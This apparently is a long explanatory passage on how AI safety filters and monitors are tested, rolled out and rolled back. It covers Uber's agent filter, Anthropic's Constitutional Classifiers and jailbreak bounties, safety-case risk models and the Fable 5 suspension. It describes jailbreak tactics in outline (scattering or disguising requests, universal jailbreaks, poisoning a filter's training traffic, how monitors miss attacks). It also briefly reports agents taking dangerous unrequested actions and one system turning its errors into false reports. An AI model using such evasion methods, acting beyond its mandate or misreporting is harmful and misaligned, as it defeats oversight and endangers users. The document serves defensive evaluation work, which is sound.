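3. They test the candidate on a "golden" set of clear-cut cases, a set of attacks and difficult borderline cases, and a sample of production traffic. It must meet preset thresholds for security, usefulness, reliability and delay, and it must do so on all three sets.
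4. A person reviews the candidate, and Uber freezes the approved lists as a snapshot.
5. The snapshot runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic, and the engineers compare its decisions with those of the active policy.
6. Uber enforces the snapshot's decisions on a limited part of the traffic.
7. If nothing goes wrong, the snapshot becomes the active policy. If something does, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the old snapshot.

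Freezing the lists ensures that Uber enforces exactly the policy it tested. Each snapshot is a configuration file, separate from the software that runs the model, so engineers can restore an old one without reinstalling anything. An automatic tool suggests changes by grouping errors from the discovery pool, but it can't edit labels, approve its own suggestions or change the active policy.

Pal and colleagues don't publish the thresholds, the length of the shadow period or the share of traffic in the limited rollout, so another company can copy the order of the steps but has to choose these values itself.

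### Uber's results and what they leave out

To test the filter, Uber built PAGE, a benchmark of 2,180 messages to and from four imaginary agents that handle office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some messages are attacks. Others are harmless but outside the agent's job, such as asking the banking agent to book a hotel. The table covers the 2,000 messages that don't mix permitted and forbidden requests.

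| What the filter was given | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | All bad messages allowed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| A list of permitted purposes | 96.8% | 83.3% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Only a list of forbidden purposes | 87.2% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 8.7% |

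The fall in bad messages allowed, from 25.0% to 4.7%, came mostly from out-of-scope messages. With only a general description, the filter already blocked over nine in ten attacks, so the fall overstates the gain against attackers.

The engineers revised the list after studying the filter's errors on the same benchmark, which could have inflated the result. To check this, they split PAGE into three parts and tested each version of the list on a part that had not been used to write it. The share of bad messages the filter allowed fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%, so the revisions seem to work on new messages. However, many attacks came from shared templates, and attacks from one template may have ended up in more than one part.

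Pal and colleagues also had several language models attack the filter and let them try again if they failed. When the attackers could read the exact list of permitted purposes, the filter still blocked more than 85% of the attacks by the most capable model. It blocked at least 90% in the other conditions. But the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of the opening attacks, and a human attacker wouldn't refuse.

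Uber reports a false-block rate under 1% and a false-allow rate under 2% for the filter in production, but gives no counts for either. Even if the filter missed nothing, Uber would need about 150 independent bad messages to claim a false-allow rate below 2% with 95% confidence, and readers can't tell whether it had that many. The evaluation also excludes attacks spread over several turns, compromised components, unauthorized tool actions and instructions hidden in documents, so the production rates are little evidence of how the filter would handle any of these.

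### Why a disagreement isn't an error

In shadow mode, the incumbent and the candidate each make a decision on every sampled request. When they disagree, either could be wrong, even though the company already trusts the incumbent. If every disagreement counted as the candidate's mistake, the candidate could never beat the incumbent. On the archive, A and B2 disagreed about 49 attacks, and B2 was right about 32 of them. This scoring would have counted those 32 improvements as errors.

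Agreement between the filters can also be misleading, because both can miss the same attack. A missed 28 of the 45 archived attacks that B2 missed. If live attacks resemble the archive, comparing the two filters will reveal at most about 38% of B2's misses.

Someone has to work out the right decision for each case, which is called adjudication. At Uber, a stronger model reads the interaction and the agent's policy and judges whether the policy permits it. The model doesn't see the filter's decision, because that might sway it. People then adjudicate the cases where the model and the filter disagree. They also adjudicate a sample of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake. Only adjudicated cases count towards the error rates.

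GitHub recommends a similar division of labor for its alerts about leaked passwords and keys. People review cases that are uncertain, contested or important, and they regularly sample cases the model judge was confident about. GitHub also tests and versions the judge's prompt, because changing it would alter the measured error rates even if the filter stayed the same.

### What shadow mode measures well

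The upper bound on B2's false-block rate will stay below 0.4% only if B2 makes at most 157 false blocks in 45,000 new requests. The service receives that many requests in about an hour, but the engineers should spread the sample over at least a week, because customers at 3 a.m. may differ from those at noon.

Suppose B2 flags 161 of the 45,000 requests. Reviewers read all 161 and find that four are attacks and 157 are legitimate, so B2 only just passes. If the engineers had counted every flag as a false block, the upper bound on the false-block rate would have been about 0.41% and B2 would have failed. The review takes a few hours and settles whether B2 passes, provided the engineers fixed the sample size beforehand. If they had checked the result every day and stopped as soon as B2 passed, they would have given it many chances to pass by luck.

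When a filter flags very little, the engineers may not need to check whether its flags are correct at all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic ran in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so even if every flag was wrong, the filter would have blocked only about one legitimate query in 2,000. Anthropic measured resistance to attacks separately, by paying people to attack the system.

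Shadow mode also works well for finding mistakes that a filter makes repeatedly. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a monitor for an AI agent system. The system sometimes turned its own internal errors into convincing but false reports. The monitor's first run on production output revealed a systematic false alarm. Wu fixed it while the monitor was still in shadow mode, where it couldn't affect scores or send alerts, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without another. This was one small system, run by its author, but a repeated false alarm is easy to spot in any log.

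### What it measures badly

B2's misses are much harder to find. At the miss rate measured in replay, it would let through four or five attacks a day among roughly 996,000 allowed requests, or about one in 220,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen allowed requests a day would find one miss about every seven months. The sample of 45,000 requests probably contains no misses.

Reviewers are more likely to find attacks that B2 missed if they read the most suspicious requests first. These might be requests that scored just below B2's threshold, that A blocked, or that came from accounts with earlier blocks. If a slower model picked out the 2,000 most suspicious allowed requests each day, and three of them were attacks, reviewers would find those three each day.

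This still doesn't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many attacks are left among the other 994,000 requests. The reviewers could read one in every 1,000 of those and count each attack they find as 1,000. The estimate would be right on average, but it would be three misses on almost every day and 1,003 about once in two years.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with auto mode, a filter for its programming agent Claude Code. Auto mode checks the agent's actions before they run and blocks dangerous ones, most of which come from an overeager agent rather than an attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a false-block rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by employees' agents (95% interval about 0.3% to 0.5%). Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses, and the filter allowed 17% of them (95% interval about 9% to 30%). An employee had refused each of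 those 52 actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

To get around the shortage, the engineers can send known attacks from test accounts through the same live route as customer requests, discard the model's answers, and count how many attacks B2 flags. Because they know how many they sent, they can calculate a miss rate. They also find out whether the filter is connected properly. One of Wu's updates was supposed to let the monitor's findings affect scores and alerts, but it silently did nothing.

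A miss rate on planted attacks applies only to attacks like the planted ones. Anthropic's filter missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, a third of its miss rate on the real dangerous actions. In later tests, Apollo Research, a safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the filter using some of these attacks, and Apollo tested it on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. The strengthened filter caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes these tests, warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

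Planted attacks can also test human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, anyone who checks hundreds of harmless requests for attacks is likely to tire in the same way. Engineers can slip a few known attacks into the review queue and correct for the share that reviewers miss.

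### What happens after a block

A filter in shadow mode blocks nobody, so its log can't show how people would react to its blocks. A customer might reword the request, complain or leave. An attacker might give up or use the refusal to improve the next attempt. The attacks in the shadow log are aimed at filter A, because attackers see only A's answers. Once B2 takes over, they may discover techniques that A stopped but B2 doesn't.

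Claude Code's older safety measure asked users for permission before most commands. Users approved 97% of the requests, but many found ways to avoid them, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. A permission request is a milder interruption than a block, but a filter that interrupts people too often could similarly push them towards something less safe.

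The disruption from a false block also depends on what happens next. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a false block therefore usually means one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands control back to the user. Logged decisions alone wouldn't have been enough to measure how often the agent recovers.

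Enforcement can also produce misleading numbers. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a block, and calls this evidence that the filter is useful. But with a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent never tries anything dangerous.

Comparing groups of users can also mislead when the users choose their own group. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The filter may well explain the difference, but users who chose auto mode may have had different habits or less risky tasks.

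### Enforcing on a small part of the traffic

In limited enforcement, the company enforces the candidate's decisions for some users and measures what happens. Assigning users at random avoids the problem with Anthropic's comparison. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single requests, because otherwise an attacker could resend a request that B2 blocks until it reached A.

Many companies expand by customer group instead. Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview on one business plan, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, while large companies still had to switch it on. Expanding this way limits the damage from a bad release and gives administrators time to prepare, but it makes comparisons weaker because the groups differ.

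Suppose B2 also passes its tests on new attack families, and the owner enforces it for 10% of accounts for two weeks. That group sends about 100,000 requests a day, including ten attacks. B2 should wrongly block about 350 requests a day, compared with 300 under A. That gives the engineers plenty of data to measure how many blocked customers reword the request and succeed, how many appeal and how many don't come back.

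The trial will provide almost no evidence about whether B2 misses fewer attacks than A. Over two weeks, B2 would miss about six attacks in this group and A about eight, a difference that chance could easily produce or reverse. The evidence that B2 stops more attacks still has to come from the archive, the new families and the planted attacks.

The owner should write down in advance what will stop the trial. For B2, the list might be:

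- A severe attack gets past B2 that A would have blocked. The engineers can check this by running A in shadow mode on the same traffic.
- B2 blocks 30 or more requests in an hour, when about 15 are expected. With steady traffic, chance alone would cause this about once in 100 days.
- More than 5% of decisions take longer than 100 milliseconds for 15 minutes in a row.
- B2 allows a planted attack that it blocked in testing, which suggests a fault in the installation.

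Each of these should return traffic to A immediately, before anyone has worked out the cause. An unnecessary return does little harm, since A was good enough the day before.

The owner also needs a rule for a trial that produces no alerts. Wu wrote the rules for judging the monitor before switching on its alerts. The monitor raised none over the next 12 days of observations, so Wu reported the share of correct alerts as undefined (zero divided by zero) and did not present the quiet period as a success. This was right, because the monitor had missed all four unfamiliar error patterns in an earlier test and could have been missing more.

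### Going back to the old filter

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn by trial and error, recommends testing both monitoring and rollback before full deployment. A rollback can fail if, for example, a file has been deleted or the old filter can't read a new message format. The engineers should practice the rollback by switching the trial accounts back to A and sending planted attacks to confirm that A is making the decisions.

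Restoring A doesn't always restore the old level of protection. If the company has upgraded the model in the meantime, A's earlier results came from tests with the old model. And if the company adopted B2 to stop a new attack, going back to A lets that attack through again. The owner then has to keep B2 despite its fault, return to A despite its weakness, or temporarily switch off the feature that attackers are exploiting.

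### When evidence expires

A test result can go out of date within weeks when the system or the attacks change. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for Anthropic. By the time Anthropic published the results on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of the review feature used in the test, and Anthropic noted that this could change the results.

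Some changes that the company controls should automatically trigger new tests. GitHub reruns its offline tests after any meaningful change to the prompt, the model, the way it builds inputs or the surrounding software. Giving an agent a new tool should also trigger new tests, because the tool allows new kinds of violation, and Llama Guard 3's results in *What Can Be Enforced?* didn't carry over from harmful text to attacks on agents.

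Changes in traffic and attacks are harder to notice. The block rate is a poor alarm because a missed attack looks like any other allowed request. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, propose an alarm that needs no human labels. Two small classifiers, one for "safe" decisions and one for "unsafe" ones, use the filter's internal signals to estimate the chance that each decision is wrong. The alarm sounds if likely errors become more frequent than on normal traffic. People then label a sample, and the developer retrains the small classifiers. If that doesn't restore the earlier performance, the developer retrains the filter itself.

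Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm by gradually adding ten kinds of harmful content that the small classifiers hadn't seen in training. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs. In a separate test of the repairs, retraining the small classifiers restored performance in 79 of 100 cases within a limited labeling budget.

However, the new material typically made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm first sounded. At the rate the researchers added it, about 420 items would have arrived by then. Attacks make up 0.01% of the invented service's traffic, so their number could grow a hundredfold and their share would still be far below 11.5%. The alarm may suit a service where misuse is common or a campaign is very large. It requires access to the filter's internal signals, and it can miss changes that don't affect the estimates it tracks.

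The owner can also give each piece of evidence an expiry date, because nobody will notice every change. The expiry dates are judgments for the invented service and don't come from a formula.

| Evidence about B2 | Repeat at once if | Repeat anyway after |
|---|---|---|
| False-block rate on live requests | The filter, its threshold or the mix of customers changes | Three months |
| Miss rate on new attack families | An unfamiliar technique gets through | One month |
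| Attack success rate with the model | The model, its instructions or its tools change | Three months |
| Adaptive attack search | The filter changes, or attackers can see more of its responses | Six months |

Results on new attack families expire soonest because attacks change fastest. Sangfor's filter encountered 15 new threats between April and June 2026, so a result from March would have been badly out of date by July. When a result expires, the owner can keep B2 on but should stop citing the result in its favor until someone repeats the test.

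### Attackers who supply the training examples

A company that updates its filter from live traffic lets attackers influence the update. An attacker could send many slightly improper requests until they look like normal use, or appeal correct blocks, hoping the company will record them as mistakes. A rival might submit harmless requests disguised as attacks so that the next filter blocks real customers.

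In Persona Guardrail's shadow mode, Uber looks for legitimate requests that its lists don't yet cover and adds them to the permitted purposes. If an attacker's requests passed as legitimate, the next policy would allow them. Uber therefore never lets traffic change an active policy automatically. It also records where examples came from, removes duplicates and limits how many can come from one source.

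Suppose the invented service's engineers draw 10,000 examples at random from a day's million requests. An attacker who sent 20,000 of those requests from one account would supply about 200 of the examples. A limit of five examples per account reduces that to five, but an attacker with 40 accounts could still supply 200. The limit makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Pal and colleagues don't report testing their own limits against anyone trying to evade them.

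Keeping variants from one campaign in the same pool also helps. If an attacker's examples ended up in both the discovery pool and the held-out tests, their wrong labels would make the damaged policy look correct. A golden set that engineers wrote, with nothing from live traffic, is safer still, but it can detect the damage only if it includes the kind of request the attacker wanted to get through.

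People can catch some of what these checks miss, which is why *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* keeps human confirmation at the start of every update. Sangfor's system sends a group of unfamiliar conversations to its staff once the group contains 30. One determined person could write that many in an afternoon, so the confirmation has to include reading the conversations.

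## Evidence required where a missed attack could be catastrophic

Most of the attacks that candidate B2 misses would do limited damage, so the owner of the invented service can judge it mainly by its average miss rate. But an average is a poor guide when one successful attack could give somebody serious help with a weapon or a major cyberattack.

Suppose an attacker needs detailed answers to ten questions to complete a dangerous project. One filter misses 1% of attempts on each question, at random. A second misses only 0.1% of all attempts, but every miss comes from one method that works on any question. The attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get all ten answers past the first filter, and about 990 of those attempts are blocked, which gives the owner plenty of warning. An attacker who knows the method can get all ten answers past the second filter in ten attempts without being blocked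 once. The second filter is therefore far more dangerous, even though its miss rate is a tenth of the first's.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as a method that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They worry most about its use by people without scientific training, who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and need specific help at nearly every step. An attack that works on only two questions in ten leaves such a person stuck. The developer therefore needs to know how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, how many requests it works on, how much its answers help, and how quickly someone can block it.

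### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are input and output filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. A language model uses it to generate training examples of both kinds, then translates, rewords and disguises them. The output filter scores the answer after every token (a word or part of one) and can cut it off partway.

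Anthropic tested a prototype filter with a two-month bug bounty, in which 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions for a reward of up to $15,000. A model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it earned at least half of that model's score. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five.

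The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so it would have failed any sensible utility gate. The bounty showed that a filter could resist a lot of skilled effort, but not that it could do so while remaining usable.

Many of the best-scoring reports owed their scores more to fooling the judge than to getting past the filter. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to match items on the checklist. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found an installation fault that had let users receive up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

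The programmer Simon Willison objected to the bounty's goal, arguing that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would still reveal concerning gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect with a simplified model of a project with many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. But real steps vary in difficulty. In the bounty, the hardest question was jailbroken in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. An attacker with some training might need help with only one step, so a partial jailbreak could be enough, which makes the universal standard much better suited to assessing the risk from novices than from experts.

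Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power, choosing thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false blocks within set limits. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters increased computing use by 23.7%. They also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

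This version covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to the prototype's wider list of topics, the false-block rate was about 1.74%, or more than 17,000 requests a day on a service the size of the hypothetical one. The bounty participants had attacked the prototype, so the usable version had so far been tested only against generated attacks.

### The public demonstration

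From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a model guarded by the new technique answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total.

No participant passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four did over the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged a second method borderline universal because it needed parts of the answer to one question and had to be changed for some others. The company paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

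The demonstration gave a rough idea of how long the filters would last against people, though Anthropic says it was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic judge whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in production it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the vulnerabilities.

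Both points are fair, but a real attacker has more than a week, may care about much more than a $20,000 prize, and can wait for someone else to publish a method.

### The 2026 successor

Later testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless material so that the input filter missed it, or have the model disguise its answer so that the output filter, which checked the answer without the request, missed it. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both filters with an "exchange" filter that checks the answer together with the request. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lighter filter in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, like the one for Gemini, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage.

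Paid testers tried to get every version to answer eight target questions. The table counts a weakness as high-risk if it let testers get answers to more than five of them in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| | Earlier design | Exchange filter | Two stages | Production version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk weaknesses found | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
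| Weaknesses per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Running cost, relative to the earlier design | 100% | 150% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| Production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |

The production version clearly uses much less compute than the earlier design. Its gain in robustness is less certain because testers found only 14 high-risk weaknesses across the two, one of them in the production version. If the two were equally strong, there would be about a 15% chance of finding no more than one of the 14 in the production version, given how many attempts each faced. That calculation treats attempts as independent, but one tester's thousands of attempts are not. The versions also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests.

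Cunningham and colleagues compare the production version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the first paper. The 0.073% they measured for their own copy of the earlier design is a closer comparison, and the production rate is about a third lower than that.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, but according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer who expects well-equipped attackers therefore has to hire similar testers.

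Disguising a request can also weaken the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks of the scattering and disguising kind to hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49.0% with the other. A novice relying on those answers would often go wrong. But the gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

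### From hours of attack to expected harm

Suppose a skilled tester needs about 30 hours to find a serious weakness. Whether that is enough protection depends on who would make the effort and what they would gain. A developer can address this question in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model is incapable of doing the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to base the argument on the safeguards.

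In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write a safety case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected large-scale harm. They assume the attacker has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer asks experts to write a set of requests that such a novice would need answered. A red team then tries to get them answered, and the developer plots the hours each member spends against the number of requests fulfilled. Banning testers' accounts would slow the test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

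The developer then converts this effort into risk:

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the harm with and without the assistant, and the difference is what the assistant adds. Safeguards count as a delay. If a novice could get the needed help from an unguarded assistant in one month, and evading the safeguards takes two more, the novice needs three months to reach the same chance of success.

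The following numbers are invented to show the calculation.

| Time the novice will spend | Share of novices | Success without the assistant | With an unguarded assistant | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.60% | 3.70% | 1.15% |

With ten attempts a year and $1 billion of damage from each success, the unguarded assistant adds $310 million of expected harm a year and the guarded one adds $55 million. A developer with a limit of $100 million a year could release the guarded version. But nobody knows the number of attempts to within a factor of two, and with 20 a year the guarded version would add $110 million and exceed that limit, even though the red team's results hadn't changed.

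Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. It assumes, for instance, that attempts are independent and that the assistant affects the risk only by saving time. A developer can choose cautious values throughout, but the model may then flag systems that are safe enough.

### How fast the developer has to respond

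A newly posted jailbreak can immediately make a red team's result out of date. In the example, the developer keeps the red team working after release, lets it search for or buy jailbreaks as a novice could, and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk approach the limit.

Clymer and colleagues test that promise with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because a novice still needs months of work after getting the answers. A one-month response is therefore fast enough. It would be far too slow for a harm that takes days, and they leave such harms as an open problem. This matters for cyberattacks, because an attacker may be able to use a working exploit as soon as the model writes it.

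The finished safety case is a tree of claims, each with its evidence. One claim is that the assistant could exceed the risk limit only by helping novices along one path. Another is that the tests, the model and the response together keep that risk below the limit, and a third is that the developer will keep the safeguards in place. The tree makes it easier to see which claim a new finding would undermine. For example, experts broke Anthropic's two-stage filter, but that would not refute a claim about novices working alone unless the experts published a method that novices could copy.

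Some claims in the tree also have weak support. In the example, the developer patches the filter during testing after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, but after release only every 24 hours. The filter therefore improves faster in testing than after release, which would normally make it look more protective than it is. Clymer and colleagues still call the test conservative, because experts judge that a novice gains nothing from answers beyond the first three each day. If the experts are wrong, the test overstates the protection. Much of the other evidence in the tree is also "expert assessment".

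The example follows a plan from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models. UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as successive steps. As Clymer and colleagues apply them, the developer first states which attacker and which harm the safeguards must stop, then describes the safeguards. In the third and fourth steps, the developer tests the safeguards and responds to the results, before and after release. In the fifth, the developer uses all of this to argue that the risk is low enough. Under this plan, the developer decides what counts as low enough but must name the attacker before running the tests.

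### What developers count as enough

These arguments became pressing in 2025, when OpenAI reported that several evaluations put its models close to its "high" risk threshold and Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for its newest model. Clymer and colleagues expected that safe releases might soon depend on safeguards like these.

In February 2025, Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to release models with dangerous capabilities if it could reduce the risks to ["acceptable levels through appropriate safeguards"], a standard that leaves a lot to judgment.

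Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company aimed to make every jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to quickly detect and stop successful attacks. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would find one.

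Unlike a miss rate, this standard covers breadth, effort and response time. But the statement doesn't define "very expensive" in hours or dollars or set a deadline for "quickly", so an outsider can't check whether Fable 5 met the standard. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence and Anthropic decided that it was enough, but the US government disagreed three days after the launch.

### The suspension of Fable 5

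Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive work and released Fable 5, which has much stronger safeguards, to everyone. On June 12 the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

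Fable 5 was suspended because Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's statement on the day of the suspension had mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, already known flaws.

The company argued that the bypass gave attackers almost nothing. In its tests, older and weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. It also objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases.

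Comparing a jailbroken model's output with what weaker models can do is a good way to judge how much the jailbreak helps. If the results are right, the reported outputs were not dangerous. The results don't show what the same technique would have produced on harder targets, though Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to the Mythos models. The government's letter gave no specifics about its concern, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which has a strong interest in the bypass being minor.

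Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce". Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong.

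If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new filter can't be the whole reason the government changed its mind. The 99% result also covers only one attack family. Along with the filter, Anthropic promised earlier government access to its models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises give the government ways to check the safeguards itself, which may have mattered as much as the filter.

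### What the stronger safeguards cost

The settlement made the service worse for some legitimate users because the new filter flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Flagged requests went to the less capable Opus 4.8, so users usually got a weaker answer rather than no answer.

From the start, Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, creating what it calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak might get an answer to a request within this margin without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic put all the reported Fable 5 jailbreaks in this group. The idea is sound if the developer has correctly separated the margin from what is dangerous, but it also lets a developer claim that any embarrassing bypass reached only the margin.

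Later changes give some idea of how wide the margin was. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Anthropic said the new cybersecurity safeguards released with Fable 5.1 produced 60% fewer false positives.

Part of that 60% came from relabeling requests under new rules, not from a filter that tells them apart better. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. The change supports Anthropic's view that this behavior was never the main danger.

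The monitoring changed too. Until Anthropic finishes a new system that stores data in infrastructure the customer controls, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without letting Anthropic keep any data. In June, Anthropic had named the 30-day retention rule as part of its defense. A safety case that relied on that rule would need new evidence for these customers.

### Agreeing on how bad a jailbreak is

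The dispute in June was partly about severity, for which the industry had no common scale. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, IT Brief New Zealand reports, and rates a cybersecurity jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond existing tools?
- For how many different offensive tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
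- How easily can somebody else find or learn it?

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the other two, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. People who agree on all four answers could still disagree about whether to withdraw the model if they weigh easy access against limited help differently.

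It also matters who does the scoring. While Fable 5 was still suspended, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a permanent process to reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, try them on models from across the industry, and rate the risk (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic ran its own comparison with weaker models after losing access to its own market. Under the proposed process, someone else would run that comparison, and could do so before the government decided whether to act.
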